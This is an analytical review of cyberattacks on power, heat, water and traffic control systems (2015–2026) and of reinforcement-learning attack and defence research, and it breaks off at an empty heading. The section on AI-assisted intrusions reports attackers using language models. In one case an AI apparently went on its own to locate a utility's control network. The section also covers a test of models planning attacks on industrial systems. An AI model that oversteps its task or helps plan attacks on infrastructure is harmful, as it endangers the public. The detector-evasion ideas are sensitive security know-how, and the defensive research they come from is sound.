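The first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack occurred on 23 December 2015, when about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies lost power. The attackers took over operators' workstations and sent false commands that opened breakers at about 30 substations, but they did not alter the measurements. They also damaged communication equipment and erased computers to slow the recovery, so staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

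A year later, on 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer or CrashOverride automatically opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for about an hour. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had wanted to do more than cut power. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. Had that worked, operators who hurried to restore power could have damaged the equipment. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over both Ukrainian attacks.

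The Triton malware, found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the plant's safety controllers, which run separately from the main control loop and shut the process down if it becomes dangerous. The attackers tried to reprogram these controllers, but a fault during the attempt caused the safety system to shut the plant down. Nobody has reported false readings or physical damage. US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack in an indictment unsealed in 2022.

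An attack in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024 again involved false measurements. According to Dragos, attackers sent commands to a district heating system's controllers, causing the controllers to report inaccurate measurements and malfunction. More than 600 apartment buildings went without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos did not attribute the attack to a known group.

### Poland, 2025

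An attack on a small Polish hydropower plant may be another case of loop manipulation. The Odessa Journal, citing the Polish outlet CyberDefence24, reports that hackers broke into the plant in August 2025. Turbine speed and output fluctuated unpredictably, and generation stopped. The fluctuations suggest that the intruders changed settings while the turbine was running, but they may have done so more or less at random.

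Far more is publicly known about the attacks of 29 December 2025, which took place during snowstorms and low temperatures. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams. Attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company.

At the farms, the attackers disabled the devices that carry readings from each substation to the grid operator and commands back. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but their local controls kept running and electricity generation continued. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that even losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

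At the large plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to erase the company's computers, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska found traces of intruders going back to March 2025, some of whom had shown particular interest in industrial control systems. It could not confirm that they were the same people.

Politicians have described the danger in stronger terms. A senior Polish minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The UK government also said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. Ormiston (2026) writes in *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* that half a million people could have lost heating.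 A loss of heating fits CERT Polska's account much better, and the figure probably comes from the number of customers the heat plant serves.

The authorities and security companies have also disagreed about who the attacker was. ESET and Dragos first blamed Sandworm, a group linked to the GRU, The Record reports. CERT Polska matched the attackers' infrastructure to Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), but could not rule out that Sandworm had taken part. In July 2026 the UK and EU member states formally blamed the FSB's Centre 16.

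Another victim came to light only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped several of its controllers and locked staff out of them, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

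Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the company first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. The attackers had entered through a wind farm and reached the heat plant over a private cellular network that a grid operator used to communicate with equipment at both sites. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by that route. It does not name a culprit for this incident, but the route through a compromised wind farm suggests that the same attacker was responsible. CERT Polska describes no false readings at the farms or at the smaller plant.

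### Caracas, the United States and Britain, 2026

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026 while US forces were seizing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have", and the *New York Times* later reported, citing US officials, that a cyberattack had cut the power. Neither account identifies the equipment involved. Because military strikes that night could also have cut the power, the cyberattack remains an allegation.

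*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other agencies, describes attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The attacks have targeted government, water and energy organisations since at least March, and the agencies attribute them to a group affiliated with Iran.

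At one victim, the attackers loaded an altered program that still did the controller's ordinary work but included new logic that overrode the instructions for keeping the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without operators being notified. The attackers manipulated the data on operators' screens as well.

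This is closer to Stuxnet than to the Polish attacks. Stuxnet fed false readings to the controller as well as the operators, whereas here the false data may have reached only the operators' screens. False data on a screen misleads the operators, but it affects the automatic loop only if the controller uses the same data, and the agencies do not specify whether it did. They report operational disruption and financial loss at some victims, but not what happened to the physical process.

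A wave of attacks on US water utilities in July 2026 was cruder. The attackers changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers, so operators could no longer monitor and control the equipment. Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, reports pressure loss and flooding, and more than 30 affected water systems in Minnesota alone. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted over 100 internet-exposed water systems targeted that month in at least 12 states. It said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. But TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that some places had to issue boil-water notices and run equipment by hand. US officials reportedly suspected Iran, but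 investigators had not reached a firm conclusion by the end of July.

Also in July, a cyberattack hit a small British power plant. The government confirmed an incident at a small generator and said there was no risk to the wider energy system, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). The reports of a four-day shutdown and a link to Iran come from the Sunday Telegraph. A government source quoted in Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* said the site was far too small to be legally required to report cyber incidents. Nobody has said publicly what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached, so outsiders cannot tell whether they manipulated its controls or simply switched them off.

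### Traffic signals

Most public information about intrusions into traffic signals comes from researchers. In *Green Lights Forever* (2014), Branden Ghena and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a working network of nearly 100 intersections with the road agency's permission. They found unencrypted radio links and default passwords, and they could change the lights on command.

They could not turn conflicting lights green at the same time. A separate hardware unit in each cabinet monitors the lamps and switches the intersection to flashing red if the controller attempts an unsafe combination. But an attacker could easily trigger the flashing red on purpose, causing congestion until a technician visited the intersection to reset it.

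The Michigan team attacked the controller, while two other projects examined the sensor data it receives. Cesar Cerrudo of the security company IOActive found in 2014 that a widely used wireless vehicle detector sent its readings without encryption or authentication, so a nearby attacker could have reported traffic that was not there. He only listened to detectors on real streets and did not alter their data.

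In 2020 the Dutch researchers Rik van Duijn and Wesley Neelen showed that they could control traffic lights by reporting bicycles that did not exist, the simplest form of false data injection. Some Dutch traffic lights accepted messages from a phone app that announced an approaching bicycle, and the researchers could send fake ones over the internet. The lights then turned green for the bicycle and held other traffic at red. The researchers said that at least ten cities were vulnerable.

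The best-known criminal case dates from 2006, when two of Los Angeles's own traffic engineers tampered with the signals at four busy intersections during a labour dispute. The city needed four days to fix them. In April 2025, pranksters in several Californian cities replaced the recorded voices at pedestrian crossings with imitations of technology executives, but did not affect the lights. There seems to be no public record of a criminal attack that used false vehicle data to disrupt working signals. Evidence about such attacks on learned traffic controllers comes from simulation.

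### How far AI helps attackers reach control equipment

Attackers have begun to use language models for work that once required knowledge of industrial equipment. The most detailed public case is an intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. An unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos's *AI in the Breach* analyses the part that concerned the utility.

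An attacker entered a Mexican water utility's office network in January. According to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the AI the attacker was using then identified a neighbouring control network without being prompted to look for industrial systems. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that the attempt to break into that network failed.

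By August 2026, US agencies were reporting AI-generated scripts that could read and change the memory of Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA and four other agencies, says attackers had disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring software. The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. The advisory describes no physical effects.

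*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) links the August warning to the attacks on water systems. The evidence for a direct connection is thin, because the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had named controllers from a different manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, in their warning about the water attacks. The experts Sabin interviewed said that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs, and that the weaknesses are old. This is consistent with the Polish attacks, in which the attackers used default passwords to get into much of the equipment.

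AI-written attack code can be inefficient. In the Polish attack on the manufacturing company, a language model probably wrote the function that destroyed files. The function overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but CERT Polska found this significantly slower than overwriting the whole file.

Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos tested how well ten unnamed models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Frenos gave the models information about potential targets and asked them to plan the steps to a specified objective. Across 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time, less than the best foreign open-weight model at 36.2%, so general ability did not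 reliably predict the result. The models used relatively simple supporting software, and better tools might raise their scores. However, they did not have to gather the information about their targets or carry out their plans on a live plant.

### A larger failure with no attacker

The blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33, was far larger in scale than any of these attacks. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, traced the collapse to rising voltage that caused power plants to disconnect one after another. The Spanish government's investigation found no evidence of a cyberattack.

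Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Such a plant might absorb 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW but only 10 at 50 MW. If its output fell while voltage was already high, it absorbed less reactive power when the grid needed it to absorb more. In feedback-control terms, these plants were actuators that did not respond to the controlled variable, voltage.

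Power flows and voltages oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, but lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume, so the voltage rose. Shortly before 12:33, plants began to disconnect, and the grid lost about 2 GW of generation within some 20 seconds. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further and more plants tripped.

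In the Spanish blackout, the operators' response to one problem made another worse, and equipment that disconnected to protect itself increased the stress on what remained. None of this required false sensor readings. An attacker who wanted to cause such a collapse would have to find the grid in a similarly weak condition or create that condition. It is also hard to tell from physical symptoms alone whether a failure was deliberate. People suspected a cyberattack in Spain where there was none, and they blamed a contractor for a real one at the smaller Polish heat plant.

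### How often attackers manipulated the loop

Thirteen of the incidents above are attacks or campaigns against industrial sites. The table leaves out the traffic cases, most of which were tests by researchers, and the Monterrey intrusion, which did not reach the control network.

| Incident | What the attackers did | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Changed valves and rotor speeds | Yes, to controller and operators |
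| Ukraine, 2015 | Opened breakers | None known |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Opened breakers | None known |
| Triton, 2017 | Tried to reprogram safety controllers | None known |
| Lviv heating, 2024 | Made controllers malfunction | Yes |
| Polish hydropower plant, 2025 | Disturbed a running turbine | Unknown |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Disabled remote view and control | None reported |
| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Tried to erase computers | None reported |
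| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Stopped controllers | None reported |
| Caracas, 2026 | Allegedly cut power | Unknown |
| US controllers, from March 2026 | Altered control programs | Yes, on operators' screens |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Locked operators out | None reported |
| British generator, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Attackers clearly manipulated a working control loop in three cases: Stuxnet, Lviv and the US campaign that began in March. The hydropower plant is a possible fourth. In six cases they switched equipment off, locked operators out or tried to erase software. Triton was an attempted attack on the safety layer, and too little is public about Caracas and the British generator to classify them. Eight of the thirteen cases had a reported physical effect, counting Triton's accidental shutdown. The total would be ten if the allegations about Caracas and Britain are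 true.

The low share of manipulation is partly to be expected, because an attacker needs to understand a plant to mislead its controller convincingly, while a default password can be enough to stop the plant. Public records probably also undercount manipulation. A stopped turbine is hard to miss, yet even that was nearly recorded as a contractor's error in Poland. An attack that kept the readings plausible and let a machine wear out early could easily be mistaken for poor maintenance, and Stuxnet went undiscovered for a long time.

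No public incident is known to have targeted a learned controller. Investigators have identified only conventional equipment: breakers, protective relays, communication devices and controllers that run programs written by engineers. This is weak evidence of how well a learned controller would withstand an attack, because few of them may have been within attackers' reach. The US campaign suggests that an attacker who can overwrite a policy could also remove the checks that keep its actions within safe limits, if those checks run on the same device.

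## Reinforcement learning as attacker and as defender, since 2016

Researchers have tried reinforcement learning for both attack and defence because it suits decisions that build on one another. The attackers who opened breakers in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 had to decide which ones to open. On a large grid, finding the most damaging choice is a hard search problem, because losing one line pushes its power onto others and changes which line matters next. Defenders also have to respond to a sequence of events, but a detector with a fixed threshold applies the same test however an attack develops, and a response plan for one failed generator may not work when four fail.

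Another reason to use reinforcement learning, Uprety and Rawat point out, was that it gathers its own experience by trial and error, whereas other machine-learning methods need a dataset of a new kind of attack before they can learn to counter it. In the work below, that experience came from simulators, so somebody still had to program the attacks or the rules for generating them.

### Learning which lines to cut

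Grid operators usually check that the grid would survive the loss of any one component, but an attacker can disable several, and the order can matter. In *Resilience analysis of power grids under the sequential attack*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues found many combinations of substations that cause a large blackout when they fail one after another. Earlier studies of simultaneous failures had missed these combinations.

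An invented example shows how this can happen. A town needs 100 MW. Line A brings power directly from a power station. Line B runs from the same station to a village with a 50 MW generator, and line X continues from the village to the town. X trips above 80 MW. If A and B fail at the same moment, the village generator still sends 50 MW over X, and half the town keeps its supply. If A fails first, all 100 MW shifts to X, X trips, and the whole town loses power before the attacker has touched B. An engineer who tests only the simultaneous failure of A and B will find the 50 MW loss but miss the 100 MW one.

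Testing every order in which lines could be cut quickly becomes impractical, since a standard test grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines has about 1.2 billion ordered sequences of four cuts. *Q-Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grid Against Sequential Topology Attacks* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2017) used Q-learning instead. The program estimates the eventual damage from each possible cut, simulates the resulting cascade of failures and corrects the estimate. On three test grids, it learned sequences that led to system failure with little effort. *Vulnerable Sequence Identification for Sequential Cascading Failure Analysis in Power Grid* (2025) applied the same general idea to a 200-node grid, adding a compact description of the network's layout to help the program learn.

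Ni and Paul, in *A Multistage Game in Smart Grid Security*, added a defender who protects selected lines. After each move, the simulator measures the cascading outages, and the attacker uses the lost lines or generation as feedback for its next move. On grids of 6 and 39 nodes, the attacker found the best attack sequences for several objectives. Ni and Paul also tried different ways of choosing the protected lines, and concluded that what the attacker learns can help the defender.

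The game greatly simplifies the defender's task. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, note that the policy does not adapt after training and that the game assumes every attack is visible. The early games also assumed that attacks always succeeded, and could not easily include the timing of cascades in the reward. *Defending smart electrical power grids against cyberattacks with deep Q-learning* addresses these two weaknesses. It uses a neural network in place of a table and tests it on 6- and 30-node grids.

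Paul, Ni and Mu argue in *A Learning-Based Solution for an Adversarial Repeated Game in Cyber–Physical Power Systems* that most work combining game theory and grid security fails to reproduce attacks in a realistic simulated environment. A more basic limit is that the simulated attackers can already switch lines off, so the results indicate where an intrusion would do the most damage but not how likely one is. The results are still useful to a planner who has money to protect ten lines and must choose which ones.

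### False data against a defender who reacts

An attacker who falsifies measurements over time must decide how large to make each false signal. Lakshminarayana, Karachiwala and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation*, for a system in which a countermeasure starts whenever a detector raises an alarm. Larger signals do more damage but are more likely to trigger the countermeasure. Suppose that a signal does damage equal to its size unless it is detected, in which case it does none, and that signals of size 2, 4 and 6 have a 10%, 50% and 95% chance of detection. The expected damage is then 1.8, 2.0 and 0.3, so the attacker's best choice is the signal of size 4.

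The real problem is harder because each alarm changes the state from which the next attack starts. For small systems, Lakshminarayana and colleagues divided the possible states into cells and calculated the best attack for each, without learning. For larger systems, where that calculation takes too long, they used Q-learning. In simulations of voltage control, the calculated attacks caused the largest voltage deviations.

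The same framework helps a defender set the alarm threshold. A false alarm activates an unnecessary countermeasure, while a missed attack leaves the plant exposed. If the countermeasure is accurate, false alarms do little harm and the threshold can be low.

### A detector that learns when to stop

Kurt, Ogundijo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Cyber-Attack Detection in Smart Grid*, built a detector that chooses after every set of readings whether to continue or to stop and declare an attack. The grid is in one of two hidden states, pre-attack or post-attack. Stopping in the pre-attack state is a false alarm and costs 1. Continuing in the post-attack state costs c per step. Every other combination costs nothing, so the detector tries to minimise

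$$P(\text{false alarm}) + c \times (\text{average delay})$$

A false alarm carries the same penalty as 50 steps of delay when c = 0.02, but only five steps when c = 0.2.

A Kalman filter, which combines new readings with a prediction from earlier ones, first estimates the grid's state. Kurt and colleagues sorted the squared length of the residual into one of four levels at each step and gave the detector the four most recent results instead of the raw readings. That makes 4⁴ = 256 possible patterns, few enough for a table with one entry for stopping and one for continuing for each pattern.

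The learning algorithm, SARSA, adjusts one entry at a time. It moves the entry for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the cost of that action plus the entry for the next choice:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + 0.1\,\bigl[r + Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\bigr]$$

Here o is the current pattern, a the action, r the cost, and o′ and a′ the next pattern and action. Suppose an attack is under way, c is 0.02, the entry for continuing is 0.30 and the entry for the next choice is 0.40. The entry for continuing rises to 0.30 + 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.40 − 0.30) = 0.312. Stopping ends the episode, so its entry moves towards the proportion of false alarms among stops on that pattern. Once trained, the detector raises the alarm when the entry for stopping is lower than the entry for continuing.

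Kurt and colleagues call the detector universal because it does not need a model of the attack it will face. They trained it on weak attacks, reasoning that a detector that can detect small deviations will also detect large ones. The attack began at step 100 in half of the 800,000 training episodes and at step 1 in the other half. If every attack had begun at step 100, a detector that stopped too early would have been trained on few attacks.

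They then tested the detector against eight kinds of attack on a simulated 14-node grid with 23 meters, and counted an attack as caught if the alarm came within ten steps.

| Result | c = 0.2 | c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps between false alarms | 947,000 | 7.9 million |
| False data that fits the grid model, caught | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| Disconnected lines, caught | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Each of the six other attacks, caught | 100% | 100% |

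The second row is the attack that Liu, Ning and Reiter had shown could evade a check that looks at one moment at a time. Kurt's detector could catch it because the Kalman filter also uses a model in which the state changes slowly. The attack shifted each voltage angle by about 0.1 in one step, ten times the standard deviation of its natural change. All eight attacks started at full strength. An attacker who spread the same shift over 100 steps would add only a tenth of a standard deviation per step, and the detector would probably miss it.

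The detector beat two others in almost every test. One measures the distance between actual and predicted readings, and the other measures the angle between them. Both judge each moment separately, so the comparison does not show whether the detector's advantage came from learning or from memory. Kurt and colleagues did not test a rule that adds up the last four squared residuals, which would have memory without learning. They also left out CUSUM, the standard test for a change in a stream of data, because it needs a model of the attack. They could have based that model on the weak attacks used to train their detector.

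### Batteries that respond to lost generators

*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* trains a policy to control a grid's batteries after an attack has succeeded. Training has three stages. First, an optimiser finds the cheapest dispatch, the set of generator outputs that meets demand within the grid's limits. Next, a simulated attacker searches for the most harmful way to reduce those outputs, by up to the equivalent of four whole generators. The policy then controls the batteries, including the reactive power they supply, while one reference generator covers the remaining shortfall.

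The policy has to respect limits on voltages, lines and batteries. Early in training, the program replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, a general method called projection. It then phases this correction out by applying a blend:

$$a_{\text{final}} = \beta\,a_{\text{policy}} + (1-\beta)\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight β rises from 0 to 1 over the first 100,000 steps of a 200,000-step run. Meanwhile, training penalizes the policy for each broken limit, and the penalty grows as violations persist. The policy is meant to need no correction by the time it goes into service, because calculating the nearest safe action takes too long in an emergency.

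The formula does not ensure safety throughout training, although the study presents the method as safe. With β at 0.25, if the policy proposes discharging at 80 MW when the grid can accept only 60 MW, the blend is 65 MW, which is still too much. This does no harm in a simulator, but in service the policy's actions are not corrected. The mathematical guarantee covers only small average tendencies of an idealised training process, so the tests are the only evidence that any particular action is safe.

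Those tests used a 30-node grid with five batteries and a 57-node grid with four. The policy kept within every limit in all 500 test scenarios, although elsewhere the paper gives the number as 5,000. Zero failures in 500 independent trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%. The attacker could hit only generators that had a battery at the same node, which favours the defence. In the detailed voltage example, the attack lowered the worst-affected voltage to 0.97 of its nominal value, still within the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05, and the policy raised it to 1.01. Line overloads were a better test, since one line's load rose to about 252 MW before the batteries relieved it.

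The learned policy took 0.21 milliseconds per decision. Solving the same battery problem directly took 817 times as much computation, and a conventional controller that planned five steps ahead took 14,805 times as much. If those ratios apply to time, they come to about 0.17 and 3.1 seconds. The direct solver would have been fast enough for many purposes on these small grids, where a control room polls its meters only every few seconds. The policy's costs differed from the optimiser's by an average of 5.2% on the smaller grid and 2% on the larger one. The policy was faster but made slightly worse decisions, which may be a worthwhile trade-off on a large grid where a solver needs minutes.

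### Moving target defence

Liu, Ning and Reiter's attack works only if each false amount reaches the right meter. Some moving target defences change the electrical properties of power lines so that the attacker's model of the grid is wrong. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the labels on the sensor readings, which requires no new equipment on the lines.

Suppose two meters on one line both read 10 and two on another both read 40. If an attacker adds 3 to both readings in the first pair, they still agree. Now suppose the defender has shuffled the meter labels, so that the attacker changes one reading in each pair instead. After the control centre restores the labels, the pairs read 13 and 10, and 43 and 40. The readings in each pair now disagree, so an ordinary residual check can detect the attack.

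ROAM works with phasor measurement units, sensors that send time-stamped readings 30 to 60 times a second. A local computer called a concentrator gathers the readings and shuffles some of their labels before sending them on. If the control centre shares a secret random number, or seed, with the concentrator, it can reverse the shuffle in about 1.5 milliseconds. Without the seed, it can restore the labels by predicting what each sensor should read and matching the arriving values to the predictions, which took about 90 milliseconds on a 14-node grid.

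Every three seconds, a deep Q-network chooses what share of the sensors to shuffle (25% to 80%), which ones to shuffle, and what proportion of those to restore with the seed. Its reward rises with the detection rate and falls with the amount of shuffling, the delay, and the proportion of false values that still reach their intended sensors.

Haider and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of attacks remained stealthy and that detection exceeded 93% on grids of 14, 57 and 118 nodes. They calculated the first figure by multiplying two rates. On the largest grid, 25.6% of false values still reached their intended sensors, and the check missed 6.6% of the sensors that false values hit, which gives 1.7%. Multiplying the rates assumes that they are independent, but false values that reach their intended sensors are probably the hardest to detect, because they are the most likely to fit the grid's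 physics.

It is doubtful how much of this comes from learning. On the 14-node grid, 30.6% of attacks were stealthy with no shuffling. Shuffling every sensor by a fixed rule and restoring the labels with the seed cut that to 0.9%, while the learned policy cut it to 2.2%. The learned policy did detect more of the affected sensors, 93% against 85%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may not have used identical attacks. But after training, the policy shuffled exactly 75% of the sensors at every step on the 14- and 118-node grids, and exactly 70% on the 57-node grid. It could still vary which sensors it shuffled, but it no longer adapted the number.

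Haider and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. It observed the grid's state, the share of sensors shuffled and the proportion restored with the seed, but not which sensors the defender had chosen. They trained it against a fixed defender, retrained the defender against it, and then retrained the attacker. The table gives the results against the original attacks first, then against the learning attacker.

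| Test grid | Stealthy attacks | Detection | Error in the targeted measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 2.2%, then 2.6% | 93.2%, then 92.5% | 14.6%, then 38.2% |
| 57 nodes | 2.9%, then 1.8% | 93.6%, then 93.8% | 31.9%, then 57.8% |
| 118 nodes | 1.7%, then 1.1% | 93.4%, then 92.1% | 5.0%, then 20.6% |

The attacker was little harder to detect but did far more damage. The paper's conclusion gives the increase in error as up to 2.6 times, but its figures for the 118-node grid show a fourfold increase. An operator would know something was wrong but have much worse data to work with.

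The hardware test used a real-time simulator of the 118-node grid with one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones. Without retraining, the policy's detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session, about ten percentage points lower than in the simulations. The defence neutralised 290 of the 342 attacked sets of readings. After each change of labels, the new ones took an average of 78 milliseconds to take effect and at most 383 milliseconds, or 13% of the three-second cycle.

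ROAM assumes that the attacker cannot break into the channel that carries the seed, modify the sensors or work out the complete shuffle within one sensor frame, which lasts at most 33 milliseconds. When the attacker did have the seed and the defender shuffled only 20% of the sensors, 46% of attacks were stealthy, more than with no defence. Restoring sensors by prediction is meant to limit this risk, but during training on the 14- and 118-node grids the policy came to use the seed for about 88% of shuffled sensors. Haider and colleagues have not yet fully tested the combined system with a stolen seed.

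The time limit gives only partial protection because each shuffle stays the same for three seconds. An attacker may be too slow to decode the first frame of a new shuffle, but if decoding took a tenth of a second, the attacker could still use the result for most of the cycle. Larger grids would take longer to decode, which would help the defender. The paper's threat model includes the links between the sensors and the concentrator, but the defence would probably not displace false values that enter there, because the control centre would return them to their original places when it reverses the shuffle.

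### Hiding the plant while the controller learns

A controller that learns by trial and error has to disturb the plant and observe the response, and an eavesdropper can learn from the same data. In *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, Mukherjee and Adetola (2021) consider an attacker who listens while the controller learns, builds a model of the plant, and later uses that model for a covert attack. Their defence adds a secret signal to the plant during learning.

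If the designer secretly adds −0.3x(t) to the earlier one-variable plant, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), an eavesdropper who records u and x will conclude that the growth factor is 0.8. The designer knows the secret signal, so they can account for it and still learn the right controller for a factor of 1.1.

Suppose the attacker later adds 1 to a single command. Ignoring the controller's response, the plant's displacement is 1, then 1.1, then 1.21. The attacker uses the wrong model and subtracts 1, 0.8 and 0.64 from the readings. This leaves errors of 0, 0.3 and 0.57 in the readings, so the attack is no longer covert.

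On a simulated 13-node grid with four generators, a covert attack was visible in the measured frequencies only when the controller had learned with the secret signal. The signal barely changed the resulting controller, shifting a few settings by 2 to 3%. According to the method's formula, it raised the minimum number of independent data samples needed for learning from 200 to 264.

The defence needs one internal point of control that the attacker can neither observe nor alter. A second test, on six linked agents, favoured the defence because Mukherjee and Adetola chose the error in the attacker's model themselves instead of having the attacker estimate a model from data. A capable eavesdropper might notice that no fixed model fits a plant with a time-varying signal in it. The protection ends with the learning phase, so a patient attacker could keep listening during normal operation, although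 the data would contain less information.

### Deceiving a learned defender

Huang, Huang and Zhu, in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2022), argue that learning gives a defender new weaknesses. An attacker can target the defender's rewards, observations and commands, just as with a learned controller, and can even lead the defender to learn a policy that serves the attacker.

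False rewards are a limited threat to Kurt's detector, the battery policy and ROAM, because none of them had to keep learning after training. If they did, they would need a reward that could be measured during operation. ROAM's training reward includes the proportion of false values that reached their targets, which its designers knew only because they had created the attacks. An operator would have to use something like the number of alarms instead, which an attacker could influence by setting off or avoiding alarms.

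False observations are a more immediate problem. The battery policy relies on reported voltages, power flows and battery charge. Its simulated attacker shuts down generators but leaves those reports accurate. An intruder with access to generator controls might also be able to falsify some of the reports, and the policy could then discharge batteries where the grid already has too much power. ROAM's policy chooses its shuffle from an estimate of the grid's state, which the attacker is trying to corrupt. Kurt's detector has only 256 patterns, and an attacker who obtained the table could look up which ones never raise an alarm.

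Freezing the policy avoids false rewards but makes the defence predictable. Algikar and colleagues warn that attackers can evade a fixed learned policy with subtle or intermittent attacks, and intermittent attacks also weaken the Bellman deviation test. Their own defence is for virtual power plants, which are companies that manage many small energy sources as if they were one plant. These companies often don't know the layout of the local grid. The defence adds a watermark to the output of some devices and checks for the response in voltages at other devices. A learned policy chooses the watermark's size and timing.

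The defence adapts by estimating the attacker's traits, including aggressiveness and stealth, and updating the estimate from the detector's results. Algikar and colleagues report effective detection on simulated local grids of 13 and 123 nodes, including some cases where the grid's layout changed. But the detector's results depend on voltages that an attacker may be able to falsify. An attacker could presumably act mildly until the defence came to expect mild attacks, then attack more aggressively.

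## Learned controllers for traffic and how they have been made to fail, since 2018

A false report can make a learned traffic controller turn a light red or brake a car within seconds. Researchers have studied such attacks in simulation. Learned controllers have also run on a real highway, where engineers have recorded shortcomings that appeared without any attack.

### How a learned signal controller works

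*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) describes a typical controller for a four-way intersection. For each of eight incoming lanes, the controller receives the length of the queue and how long the front vehicle has waited. Roadside sensors can supply these numbers, or vehicles can report them by radio. A small neural network uses the 16 numbers to pick one of eight phases, each a set of green lights that do not conflict. The phase lasts 10 seconds, including 3 seconds of yellow if the lights have to change.

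During training, the policy earns a reward for each interval:

$$r = \frac{\text{fall in waiting time}}{200} + \frac{\text{fall in queue length}}{40}$$

Waiting time is the total, in seconds, for the vehicles at the front of each lane. If it falls from 120 to 80 while the queues shrink from 24 vehicles to 20, the reward is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Training took 100,000 decisions, or about eleven and a half days of simulated traffic. The simulator calculates the reward from the vehicles' true positions. After training, the policy no longer changes and relies only on the reports.

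In simulation this controller kept the average waiting time to 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds for a fixed schedule. But a fixed schedule is easy to beat, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticises the field for relying on it as a baseline when adaptive control is the prevailing practice. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut delay by 46.3% relative to fixed timing but by 34.4% relative to a signal that responds to vehicle detectors, which implies that the detector-based signal cut delay by about 18% relative to fixed timing.

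### Learned control on real roads

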